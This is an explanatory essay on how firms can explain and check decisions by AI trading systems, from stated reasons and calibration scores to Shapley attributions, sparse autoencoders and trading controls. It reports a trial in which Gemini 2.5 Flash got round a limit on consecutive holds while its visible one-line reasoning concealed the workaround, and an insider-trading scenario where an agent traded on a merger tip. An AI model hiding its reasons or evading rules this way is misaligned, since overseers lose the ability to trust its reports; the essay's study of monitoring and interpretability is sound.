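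The confidence score was 0.72, but Nof1 does not define which outcome it is the probability of. If it is the chance of reaching the target before the stop, the forecast is bold. Before fees, the trade would make about $1,840 at the target and lose about $1,030 at the stop, so it breaks even at a probability of 36%. At 72%, the expected profit is about $1,040, or a tenth of the account from one trade.

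Reported confidence varied widely among the models, with Qwen3-Max routinely the highest and GPT-5 the lowest. Nof1 found that the scores appeared unrelated to actual performance. But its prompt made position size depend partly on confidence, so the scores could still affect how much money a model risked.

The format has two other weaknesses as a way of getting reasons before trades. In the published output, the direction, leverage and quantity come before the justification. If the model wrote the fields in that order, it wrote the trade before the justification, although its longer reasoning text came before both. Putting the justification first would have no drawback. The justification is also empty in the published decision to hold, so the format can leave a decision not to trade unexplained.

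A trial version of the contest shows why a short reason cannot replace the reasoning text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not compete in the season itself, could hold its position at most three times in a row and had a one-line field for its visible thinking. Its internal reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. The model then issued a new trading plan, put a neutral line in the visible field and went back to holding. Anyone who read only that line would have mistaken this workaround for a routine change of plan.

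### Whether the reason becomes a formality

Sceptics expect agents to fill in the form and then trade as they would have done without it, and there is good evidence for this. Barton and colleagues tried to restrain a later fleet, which traded mostly simulated money at live prices, by requiring agents to state how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position by force. The agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but chose the same sizes as before. The exchange forcibly closed 5.8% of the positions for which agents had stated the distance and 1.2% of the others. Barton and colleagues suspect that agents stated the distance when they were about to trade aggressively.

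A model can also follow the rules without explaining its decisions well. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had five models trade simulated money for 30 days and state which rules they had checked before each decision. A program scored whether the decisions followed the rules, and a language model scored the explanations, both on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.847 for following the rules but only 0.623 for its explanations. Many of its compliant decisions contained hardly any checking, and some relied on incorrect information about its own holdings. Poor explanations are not inevitable, since Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0.872 for following the rules and 0.882 for its explanations.

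The explanations were still useful when orders broke the rules. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max often exceeded the limit on how much they could hold in one asset. Their recorded reasoning showed that they often knew the rule but added up their existing holdings, the new order and the price change incorrectly. A developer who knows this can give the agent a calculator instead of repeating the rule more forcefully.

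Software can also enforce some parts of a reason. Agents in Barton and colleagues' fleet could attach a stop and a target to an order, and in 131 exits of this kind, no agent abandoned its plan. By contrast, all ten agents sampled had left their free-form journals empty. Enforcement can still fail, as it did when a software error left 24 of 35 new positions in one 48-hour period without their intended protection.

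The claim and the confidence are harder to enforce, but a firm can score them. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Imagine three agents that each make 100 forecasts like the one in the table and are right 55 times:

- The first always states 90%. Its score is 0.37.
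- The second always states 55%. Its score is about 0.25.
- The third states 70% for half its trades and 40% for the rest, and is right 70% and 40% of the time. Its score is 0.225.

The first agent reports its confidence only as a formality, and this shows in its score. The second agent is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that constant forecasts of this kind don't show which predictions are more likely to be correct. Only the third agent's confidence would help a firm decide which trades to put more money into.

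Outside trading desks, researchers already score agents this way. *Foresight Arena* (2026) has agents commit to forecasts before a deadline and scores them once the outcome is known. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four models made very similar forecasts and that none beat the betting market. The models differed sharply in calibration and in how honestly they reviewed their own mistakes, which a count of correct predictions would not have shown. Ren and colleagues cite a test on prediction markets, KalshiBench, in which every model was overconfident and extra reasoning made calibration worse.

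An agent whose forecasts are right 55% of the time needs about 400 independent forecasts before its record is two standard errors better than a coin toss. Trades on the same day are not independent, because they share the same market. Barton and colleagues found that ignoring this made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. At that ratio, the agent would need 2,500 forecasts instead of 400. An agent that trades often might make that many in months, but one that trades rarely could be out of date first. Until then, a firm can at least reject any reason that doesn't include both a measurable effect and a date.

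Scores also cannot show whether an agent traded for a forbidden reason. An agent that trades on merger tips will forecast very well and may have the best Brier score in the firm. For detecting insider trading, the list of inputs matters more than the forecast. But if an agent repeatedly states a 55% probability and is right 90% of the time, a compliance officer has good reason to check whether it is using inputs it did not list.

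## The case for deriving reasons from the model

A compliance officer who suspects that an agent used an input it did not list can look for that input in the model that made the decision, without relying on the agent's own account. If the model is simple, reading its formula is enough. If it is more complicated, software has to work out how much each input contributed, or what the system would have done with different inputs.

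### Models that people can read

The strictest version of this view would allow only models that need no separate explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, makes the best-known case for it. Explanation software often fits a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin argues that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, while an imperfect one gives some wrong explanations, and nobody knows which. If an imitation agreed with the original 90% of the time, a firm that places 1,000 orders a day would get about 100 explanations a day for something other than the order it placed.

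An imitation can always agree with the original model and still rely on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS could have produced those scores without using race. In trading, good news and rising prices tend to occur together, so an imitation might attribute a purchase to momentum when the original model used only the news.

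A readable model is usually one whose designers have restricted its form, though Rudin gives no single definition. They may limit it, for example, to a handful of terms, to a sum of separate effects, or to an output that never falls when a certain input rises. The fictional scoring model meets all three restrictions. A trader can also add information that the model lacks. A trader who learns that the headline is false can subtract 1,600 shares and see that the system should have sold 650, whereas with a black box nobody would know how much to subtract.

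Models with fewer inputs are also less likely to use wrong data. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and Rudin notes that if people mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms contain an error. If a trading model had 40 inputs, each independently wrong 1% of the time, a third of its orders would rely on at least one wrong number.

### Curves, formulas and code

The fictional model is a special case of an additive model, in which each input has its own curve, not necessarily a straight line, and the score is the sum of the curves' values. The firm might find that news scores above +1.5 have no more effect than a score of +1.5, perhaps because the price has already reacted to such news. It would then flatten the news curve at 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and today's score would be -0.5 + 1.2 - 0.15 = 0.55, for a purchase of 550 shares. Anyone can still look up the three values and add them. A plain additive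 model cannot represent a rule that news matters only when trading volume is high, but its designers can add a term for those two inputs and show it as a small table.

Many trading firms already write their signals as formulas, called formulaic alphas. The survey *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* (2026) defines one as a symbolic expression that turns market data, such as prices and volumes, into a score for every share. A simple example is today's price minus its 20-day average, divided by the standard deviation over the same 20 days. According to *FactorMiner* (2026), a published collection of 101 such formulas shows that a small library can be both diverse and effective.

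Software can now search for formulas in bulk, and the results can be hard to read. In *Adjustment-Anchor Dependence in Formulaic Alpha Languages* (2026), each formula has at most 20 symbols, which a patient person can follow. But the system keeps up to 50 formulas and combines them using another model that it refits every day, so explaining one order could mean reading 1,000 symbols along with that day's combination. *FactorMiner* also warns that deeply nested formulas are harder to interpret. In an extreme case from engineering, *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports a 191-element formula fitted to data on aircraft wing sections, and prints it with 12 terms left out. Part of the problem is that few tests reward clarity, as *AlphaEval* (2025) notes, so little steers search programs toward shorter formulas.

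Language models can also write the strategy and leave the trading to the code. Sharma and Shroff (2026), in *AlgoEvolve*, have a language model propose trading strategies as Python programs, test them and improve them over many rounds. In *MadEvolve* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code rewrote the parts of a strategy that decide how much to trade and how to execute it, while the forecast stayed fixed. One rule it found makes positions grow faster than the strength of the signal. If the fictional system squared its score, for example, it would buy about 900 shares at today's 0.95 but only 40 at a score of 0.2, instead of the current 200. The simulated 2024 profit of the *MadEvolve* strategy rose from $82,615 to about $460,000 after this and earlier changes.

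Code of this kind explains each order as fully as a rule that a person wrote. The rule itself is less well explained, because the search kept it for scoring well on past data. When a policy exists in both English and code, the code is the faithful explanation because it is what trades. In *The Time Value of Evolution* (2026), a language model writes the trading policy in plain English and then translates it into a small program that produces the buy and sell signals. The system rejects programs that repeatedly fail to compile or that make fewer than ten trades, but a program can pass both checks and still do something different from what the English text describes.

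Some systems make decisions that people can't follow, even when they can follow some of the steps. In *To Trade or Not to Trade* (Emmanoulopoulos, Olby and colleagues, 2025), language models write equations for how a share price moves, along with code to simulate it. The simulations estimate possible losses, and anyone can retrace those estimates. Another language model then reads the estimates together with a summary of the news and chooses to buy, sell or hold. If it buys despite the estimated loss, the equations explain how the loss was estimated but not why the model bought.

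### What readability costs

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful numbers, and calls this usual objection to them a "myth". In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions far more than the choice of algorithm did.

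A 1% difference may not matter much in an electricity grid, but it does in trading. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, used a language model's reading of news alerts to predict whether individual shares would rise or fall. They fed a simple regression either the model's raw internal numbers, which have no readable meaning, or labelled concepts that they had extracted from those numbers. Then they simulated portfolios based on the predictions:

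| Inputs to the regression | Correct direction | Sharpe ratio, all companies weighted equally | Sharpe ratio, weighted by company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw internal numbers | 50.90% | 3.67 | 1.55 |
| 10 labelled concepts | 50.92% | 3.44 | 1.73 |
| 50 labelled concepts | 51.14% | 3.84 | 1.71 |
| All 7,278 labelled concepts | 51.45% | 5.22 | 1.99 |

The first and last rows give Rudin's position some support, because the inputs with readable labels did better than the ones without. But only the version with ten concepts is short enough for a person to follow. Using all the concepts instead of ten raised accuracy by about half a percentage point and the Sharpe ratio from 3.44 to 5.22. The gain is smaller when large companies are given more weight, but few trading firms would give it up for a shorter explanation.

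Rudin considers a rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) presents this as placing the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box. A trading firm could hardly ever meet that burden, because an equally accurate readable model might exist that nobody has found. Rudin is also mainly concerned with decisions that deeply affect people's lives, such as bail, and a share purchase seldom does. Her weaker proposal, which suits trading better, would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A risk committee could already ask for that comparison. Rudin concedes that building a good readable model takes expertise and a lot of computation, but the committee would at least know how much accuracy the firm gains from the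 black box.

### Dividing a decision among its inputs

A firm that keeps an unreadable model can still compute an attribution for each decision, a set of numbers showing how much each input moved the decision away from a baseline. The usual method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's gains fairly among its members. SHAP is software that applies it to models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), by Tatsat and Shater of Barclays, lists SHAP among the established tools for explaining credit scores and fraud alerts.

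The Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n - |S| - 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) - v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, including the empty set. The number of inputs in S is |S|, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have today's values and all the others have their baseline values. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when input i also switches from its baseline to today's value. The first bracket weights this change by the probability that exactly the inputs in S switch before i, if the inputs switch one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is thus the average effect of switching an input, over all possible orders.

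In the fictional system, n is 3 and the natural baseline is 0 for every input, since that is their mean. For news, the calculation has four rows:

| Inputs already switched | Score before news switches | Score after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1/3 |
| Momentum | -0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1/6 |
| Value | -0.15 | 1.45 | 1.6 | 1/6 |
| Momentum and value | -0.65 | 0.95 | 1.6 | 1/3 |

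The weighted average is 1.6. The same steps give -0.5 for momentum and -0.15 for value. The three numbers add up to 0.95, because Shapley values always sum to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. At 1,000 shares per point, they account for all 950 shares in the order.

The change is the same in each row because the formula only adds terms together. It would differ under a rule that buys 1,000 shares if news and volume are both high and otherwise does nothing. Today both are high, and on the baseline day neither is. If news switches first, the rule buys nothing until volume switches too, so volume gets credit for all 1,000 shares. In the opposite order, news gets the credit. Each order has a weight of one half, so each input is credited with 500 shares.

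That division is fair but easy to misread. A trader who learns that the news was false might subtract the 500 shares attributed to it and keep the other 500, even though the rule would have bought nothing without the news. An attribution equals the effect of removing an input only if that input does not interact with the others. This is true of the scoring formula but of few neural networks.

### Baselines, correlated inputs and computing time

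An attribution depends on what the decision is compared with. Suppose yesterday momentum was -1, value was -0.5 and news was 0, for a score of -0.65. With yesterday as the baseline, momentum and value receive nothing because they have not changed, and news receives the whole difference of 1.6. This explains why the system bought today after selling yesterday, whereas a baseline of zero explains why it bought at all.

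A third possible baseline is the average day in a week of excellent news, with a news score of 1.5 and the other inputs at 0. The baseline score is then 1.2. The attribution to news is only 0.4, and the total is 0.4 - 0.5 - 0.15 = -0.25, which explains why the system bought 250 fewer shares than it would on such a day. All three calculations are correct. But someone who sees "news: +0.4" without the baseline could easily conclude that the headline hardly mattered, so a firm that stores attributions has to store the baseline with them.

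Correlated inputs raise a different problem. To calculate v(S), the software has to fill in the inputs outside S. It can insert baseline values without regard to the inputs in S, but this may create a day that never occurs, such as one with a soaring price and no news. It can instead insert the values expected given the inputs in S, which keeps the days realistic but can credit an input that the model ignores.

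Suppose a system's score is 0.8 × news. Momentum is not in the formula but has a correlation of 0.5 with news, and both are +2 today. When only momentum is known, the expected news score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the expected output is 0.8. The Shapley value of momentum is the average of 0.8 (if it switches first) and 0 (if it switches second), which is 0.4. News receives the remaining 1.2. Momentum therefore receives credit for 400 shares even though it is not in the formula, much as race received credit in ProPublica's model. With fixed baseline values, news would receive all 1.6.

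*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports benefits from Causal SHAP, a variant that accounts for dependencies among inputs. Such variants can help someone learn what information was available in the data. But fixed values are the safer choice for finding out what drove one order, provided the reader knows that some of the imagined days are unrealistic.

The calculation can also take too long, because exact Shapley values require the model's output for every set of inputs. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) describes a system that uses three inputs to look for manipulation in Indian options trading. Three inputs form only eight sets, counting the empty one, so the researchers could calculate exact Shapley values for every alert. They first froze the model and checked that rerunning it reproduced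 the original scores to within 5 × 10⁻¹³. Forty inputs form about 1.1 trillion sets, and a computer that evaluates a million sets per second would need almost 13 days to explain one order.

In practice, software samples the possible orderings of the inputs at random. For the rule about news and volume, news gets credit for either 0 or 1,000 shares in each sampled ordering. The estimate has a standard error of 50 shares after 100 samples and 5 shares after 10,000. The rough estimate is enough for a trader who wants to stop an order, and an auditor can wait for the more precise one. Other attribution methods are faster but may produce different attributions for the same order.

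### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual is a changed version of the inputs, used to see whether the decision changes too. Without the news item, for example, the fictional system sells 650 shares instead of buying 950. A trader can use that explanation at once, because it involves no weights or averages and requires no knowledge of Shapley values.

Counterfactuals answer "why not" questions, as Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, put it. They distinguish five types, some of which explain a single decision and others a system's behaviour in general. In trading, the most useful question is often "Why did the system not sell?" Usually the answer is the smallest change that would have made it sell. Changing one input at a time, there are three candidates:

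- News falls from 2 to below 0.81.
- Momentum falls from -1 to below -2.9.
- Value falls from -0.5 to below -3.67.

The smallest change that would have stopped this purchase is in news, at about 1.2 standard deviations. Value would have had to change by more than three standard deviations, so a high valuation alone would almost never have stopped it.

Counterfactuals work well for the rule about news and volume, because removing either input cuts the order from 1,000 shares to zero. They work badly for a rule that buys 1,000 shares when either input is high. If both are high, removing just one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Shapley values credit each input with 500 shares under both rules. A firm that calculates both the Shapley values and the effect of removing each input can tell the two rules apart, though either method alone can mislead it.

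People also tend to read more into a counterfactual than it supports. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns which income and account balance would have led to approval. The applicant naturally assumes that a higher income would also be enough and that small changes to other factors do not matter. Both assumptions can be wrong for a complex model. In the scoring formula, every news score below 0.81 leads to a sale, but a neural network might sell at 0.8 and buy again at 0.5. A firm using such a network would have to test the values in between before telling a trader that weaker news means a sale.

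A counterfactual also does not reveal that an input is wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. The counterfactual for the 950-share order shows that the order depended entirely on the headline, so the trader knows to check the headline first. But the counterfactual would be the same if the headline were true.

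### Actions that pay off later

A forecasting model's output can be explained by that day's inputs. Reinforcement learning systems are harder to explain because they may act now for a later reward. For example, the system of a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, might hold 2,000 unwanted shares shortly before the close. Selling them at a discount costs $40, while keeping them overnight carries an expected penalty of $100. The sale looks foolish if only the $40 loss is considered, and the penalty that explains it will never appear in the accounts because the sale prevented it.

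Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty*, trained a market-making system with this kind of objective. It maximises the firm's cash plus the value of its shares at the close, minus a penalty for the shares it holds along the way. The penalty grows with the square of the holding, so doubling the holding quadruples the penalty, and it becomes steeper as the close approaches. The researchers also trained versions that allow for errors in their model of the market, and these responded differently to unwanted shares, volatility and imbalances between buying and selling. Such findings describe how a system generally behaves but do not explain any one quote.

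The value function of a reinforcement-learning system estimates the total reward, now and later, that will follow an action, so reasons derived from it can include future effects. In the example, it would give about -$40 for selling and -$100 for keeping, so the reason to sell is that selling is expected to lose about $60 less. An attribution can divide the estimate among the inputs.

*Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) does this for agents trading in the same market. It uses integrated gradients, a method that moves the inputs step by step from a baseline to their actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each. For each combination of price, time and remaining inventory on a grid, the researchers attributed the estimated value of the agent's chosen action to the inputs. Early in training,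 the attribution for price fell almost to zero, and inventory and time accounted for nearly everything. The published results average these attributions over the grid, but each attribution explains a single choice.

The same study shows that such attributions can leave out influences on an agent's trading. The agents seemed to learn that they were dealing with another trader, most likely because the other's trades affected their rewards during training. The other trader was not an input, so no attribution to the inputs could show its influence. Someone who saw only that an agent ignored the price might therefore conclude that it traded as if it were alone in the market.

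Explanations of single actions on real portfolios are rare. *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy* (2024) uses SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the agent's behaviour around one decision, to explain why an agent had put a certain share of its money into Apple and Adobe at a particular moment. The paper leaves for later work the question of whether investors would interpret the results correctly. Another approach is to generate a counterfactual market, as similar as possible to the real one, in which the agent would have chosen differently. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes several such methods, which would suit a trader who asks why the system did not wait.

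A firm can also replace the trained policy with a readable one. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) started with an opaque system that could buy one unit of an asset, sell one short or do nothing. A standard ranking of its inputs helped little because most appeared important. The researchers then trained a simple linear policy to imitate the system, with more emphasis on moments when the choice of action greatly affected the expected reward. The linear policy's weights showed a simple rule: buy if the orders waiting at the best buying price are larger than those at the best selling price, and sell if they are smaller.

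The researchers called the linear policy's performance satisfactory, but the test was easy. Trading was free, and the system hardly needed to plan ahead, which is the difficulty that sets reinforcement learning apart, so the researchers stopped its training after one iteration. Rudin's objection also applies. The rule describes the imitation rather than the original system, so a firm that wants a guaranteed explanation has to trade on the rule itself.

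Some researchers design the policy to be readable. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025) describes a system that trades electricity for solar power producers using weights that anyone can inspect. The largest weight is on upward revisions to the solar output forecast. Recent price volatility has a negative weight, which reduces the system's exposure when trading conditions are uncertain. The largest weights stayed nearly the same across training runs and test periods. A firm could use the weights to calculate what contributed to each order as easily as it could for the 950 shares, but it would still have to infer which later reward the system was trained to pursue.

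### Looking inside a language model

If a language model produced the news score, attribution to the inputs shows that the +2 contributed 1,600 shares, but not why the headline received a +2. To find out, researchers study the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether the model represents some property. In the insider-trading scenario, an agent bought shares after a tip about a merger. A firm could collect activations from thousands of messages, label which messages contain confidential merger news, and train a probe to recognise them. If the probe detected such news just before a purchase that the agent attributed to public analysis, the firm would have good reason to hold the order. But a probe only shows that the information is present in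 the network, and the agent may have read the tip and traded for another reason.

A sparse autoencoder looks for many concepts at once. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Tatsat and Shater give the equations in their basic form. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

h = ReLU(W₁x + b) and x′ = W₂h

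where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to minimise ‖x - x′‖² + α‖h‖₁. The first term penalises any difference between the original activations and their reconstruction x′. The second penalises large values in h, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry in h is called a feature, and ideally it responds to one recognisable concept. Researchers can read a feature, or they can turn it up or down and watch how the model's output changes.

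Chen, Didisheim and colleagues applied such an autoencoder to Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, covering subjects from finance to cooking. Using sample texts, they found 7,278 features that responded to 46 economic topics. They then gave the model Wall Street Journal articles and asked it whether the news in each would raise or lower a particular economic quantity, such as employment or the interest rate on bonds.

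For each article, the researchers measured how strongly the model preferred "increase" to "decrease", using the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. They calculated a feature's contribution by multiplying its activation by the sensitivity of that preference to the feature, then summing over the article. For forecasts of business investment, corporate finance topics accounted for 61% of the contributions. For the interest rate on highly rated corporate bonds, financial market topics had the largest share, 31%, most of it from fixed income. When the researchers asked the model which topics mattered, its answers agreed only partly with these measurements.

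The measurements are approximations. Sensitivity means the effect of a tiny change, and a tiny change can have no effect on a decision that a large one would reverse. The rule that buys when news and volume are both high is an example, because a slightly lower news score would still count as high. A network that has learned something similar could give either concept a contribution near zero. Changing a feature substantially is therefore a stronger test, and Chen, Didisheim and colleagues did this three times:

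- Interest rates. During the 2008 crisis, the model wrongly predicted that the rate on three-month US government debt would rise, and overlooked the central bank's likely response. Turning up a feature for quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds, made the model predict a fall, in line with professional forecasters.
- Risk aversion. Turning up a feature for caution moved the model smoothly from a share fund towards government bonds. It did not disturb an easy choice between two equally risky projects worth $12 million and $7 million. Telling the model in the prompt to be more risk-averse eventually made it choose the worse project.
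- Optimism. The model rated 67.6% of company news alerts as positive. Turning down a feature for positive sentiment reduced this to 58.4%, and the Sharpe ratio of a simulated portfolio rose from 4.24 to 4.51. Asking for less optimism in the prompt cut the positive share to 0.2% or less.

These results show that the features can influence the model's assessment of the news, but not that a particular feature was responsible for a particular rating. To establish that, someone would have to switch the feature off for the headline in question and check whether the rating was still +2.

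Tatsat and Shater ran a test closer to this on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. They used pairs of prompts about simple financial relationships, such as the effect of growing revenue on a share price, and altered one prompt in each pair to mislead the model. While the model processed the misleading prompt, they replaced parts of its activations with those from the correct one. If the right answer became more likely, the replaced part had helped to produce it. The parts that mattered most were in the eighth and tenth layers, while some in the ninth made the right answer less likely. Knowing these locations is useful to a developer but means little to a trader.

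In experiments with Gemma-2B, Tatsat and Shater used the model's features, labelled in words, to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that predicts from a headline whether a share will rise or fall. The most important features concerned financial terms, ticker symbols and place names. A risk officer could reasonably ask why place names should affect a forecast, but wouldn't know to ask without the labels. In another experiment, Tatsat and Shater strengthened a feature for credit risk while the model rated statements about companies' finances. The number of "very positive" statements it rated correctly rose from 654 to 953, and the number of neutral statements it mistook for "somewhat positive" fell from 132 to 36.

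The language models in both studies made forecasts or rated texts, and none chose an order. An agent that reads several sources, calls tools and remembers earlier trades would be harder to study, because the cause of an order may lie in something it read days before. The firm also needs access to the model's activations, which it has if it runs an open model such as Gemma on its own computers. If it rents a model from a vendor, it ordinarily receives only the model's text and proposed orders.

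## The case for watching outputs instead of reasons

A firm can check every order its model proposes even if it cannot look inside the model, and some practitioners would focus on the orders regardless. In its February review of AI in trading, FMSB argues that attempts to explain the inner workings of increasingly complex models "will face practical limits". It wants firms to put more effort into monitoring what the models produce, and into independent controls that are stricter where a bad output could do more harm.

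A firm can compare a few thousand of a neural network's forecasts with the prices that followed to learn how accurate the network is and whether it is getting worse, even if nobody can explain any single forecast. FMSB expects firms to validate the model too, and to establish at a minimum that it gives the same output under equivalent conditions. Limits on price, order size and positions contain the harm from wrong forecasts. These limits operate outside the AI, so a model that fails in a way nobody understands still cannot send an order that exceeds them.

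FMSB also thinks a model's risk depends more on the scope and complexity of its task than on the technique it uses. A neural network that predicts trading volume may be harder to understand than a short program that picks which shares to buy, yet do less damage when it fails. If so, a rule requiring explanations for every neural network would direct much of the effort to the wrong systems.

The review sets no standards. It draws on discussions with FMSB's members, some of whom have a commercial interest in using models they cannot explain. It assumes that people supervise the trading and can step in, and that no generative AI places orders directly. FMSB accepts that the risks would change if AI traded without supervision or became part of the controls. Its argument is therefore stronger for price forecasts and execution algorithms than for language-model agents that trade on their own, like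 those in Alpha Arena.

### When a supervisor might accept less explanation

In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) consider when supervisors could let a financial firm use a model it cannot fully explain. They wrote the paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, though the views are their own. Most of their examples concern lending, insurance and bank capital, but a similar arrangement could apply to trading.

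They share some of FMSB's doubts about explanation methods. A small change in a model's inputs can lead to a very different explanation, and there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. They also find it ironic that existing guidance on model risk demands the most explanation for models that are hardest to explain. Firms must apply stricter requirements to riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain will probably get a high risk rating if the firm uses it for something important.

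The proposal is a conditional waiver for complex models that fall only a little short of the firm's standard for explainability. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, and the supervisor would also consider how risky the use is. In return, the firm would frequently test whether the model's outputs are stable and repeatable, monitor those outputs and strengthen human oversight. Circuit breakers would halt the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations. If the model could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm would also have to be ready to stop using it as soon as a flaw appeared.

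Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat explanation as the normal requirement and allow an exception only if the firm meets certain conditions, whereas FMSB would shift the emphasis to outputs for complex models in general. The first condition could be hard to meet in trading, where results are noisy and a model that clearly beats a simple one in one period may lose to it in the next.

Language-model agents could fail the repeatability test because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain, a language model chooses each word partly by a random draw. An agent that buys on one run and sells on the next would also fall short of FMSB's minimum for validation. Anyone who argues that such agents don't need to be explainable because their outputs are easy to monitor has to address this inconsistency first.

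### From the price collar to the kill switch

Trading firms already have many controls that work without reasons, and the EU and UK rules require most of them. Several act before an order leaves the firm:

- A price collar blocks an order whose price is too far from a reference, such as the last trade.
- Size limits cap the number of shares in an order and its value in money. A firm needs both, because 5,000 shares could cost €5,000 or €5 million.
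- Position limits cap what the firm may hold in total, so they can stop a series of small orders that each pass the size limits.
- Message limits cap how many orders, changes and cancellations a system can send.
- A repeated-execution throttle counts how often a strategy has run. After a set number of runs it disables the system until a designated person switches it back on.

A firm can set a limit as a hard block or a soft block. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises Britain's banks and largest investment firms, explained the difference in its *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup. An individual trader can override a soft block but not a hard one. A soft block is in effect a warning, and firms usually set it at a lower level than the hard block so that the trader sees it first.

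Real-time alerts cover trading once it has begun. Macfarlanes notes that they can lead a firm to restrict or stop a whole algorithm, whereas a hard or soft block applies to a single order. The last resort is the kill switch. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. The algorithm identifiers let it cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades.

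Suppose that the fictional firm's share last traded at €20, that about a million shares change hands on a normal day, and that the system offers to pay up to €20.10. With plausible settings, the 950-share order passes every control:

| Control | Setting | The order |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 5% of the last price | 0.5% above it |
| Order size | Soft block at 3,000 shares, hard block at 5,000 | 950 shares |
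| Order value | €100,000 | €19,095 |
| Position limit | 20,000 shares | 950 shares after the purchase |
| Message limit | 100 a minute | 1 |
| Repeated-execution throttle | 3 runs a day | First run |
| Real-time alert | More than 1% of a normal day's trading | About 0.1% |

No one has a reason to use the kill switch either. Tighter limits would not solve the problem. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the soft block at 3,000 shares gives a warning about once in 400 trading days. A limit of 900 shares would catch today's order, but it would also stop 36% of all the orders the system produces.

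Watching many orders together works better. Suppose the news feed breaks and reports +2 every day. The average order then moves from zero to a purchase of 1,600 shares. The five-day average normally has a standard deviation of about 440 shares, so the average for a week of such orders would be more than 3.5 standard deviations from normal. The firm could find the broken feed without knowing the reason for any order. But one false headline on one morning barely affects the average.

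### Knight Capital's 100-share trades

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because one server still had old code. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure back several years. Knight's router split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, but left it on the servers. Two years later it moved the code that counted filled shares, which Power Peg had used to detect when a parent order was complete, and never tested Power Peg again.

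In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. When orders with that flag reached the eighth server, it sent child orders continuously, no matter how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

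Those trades covered about 397 million shares, or roughly 100 shares each, so a size limit on individual child orders would probably have stopped very few of them. But the totals were absurd, at about 1.9 million shares for each small customer order.

Explaining each child order would hardly have helped. The router could have correctly linked every one to a customer's order, so each explanation would have looked reasonable by itself. Staff would also have received about 1,500 explanations per second, and they did not act on even the 97 emails that an internal system sent them between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30. Those emails identified the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled", which pointed to the cause of the disaster before it began. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

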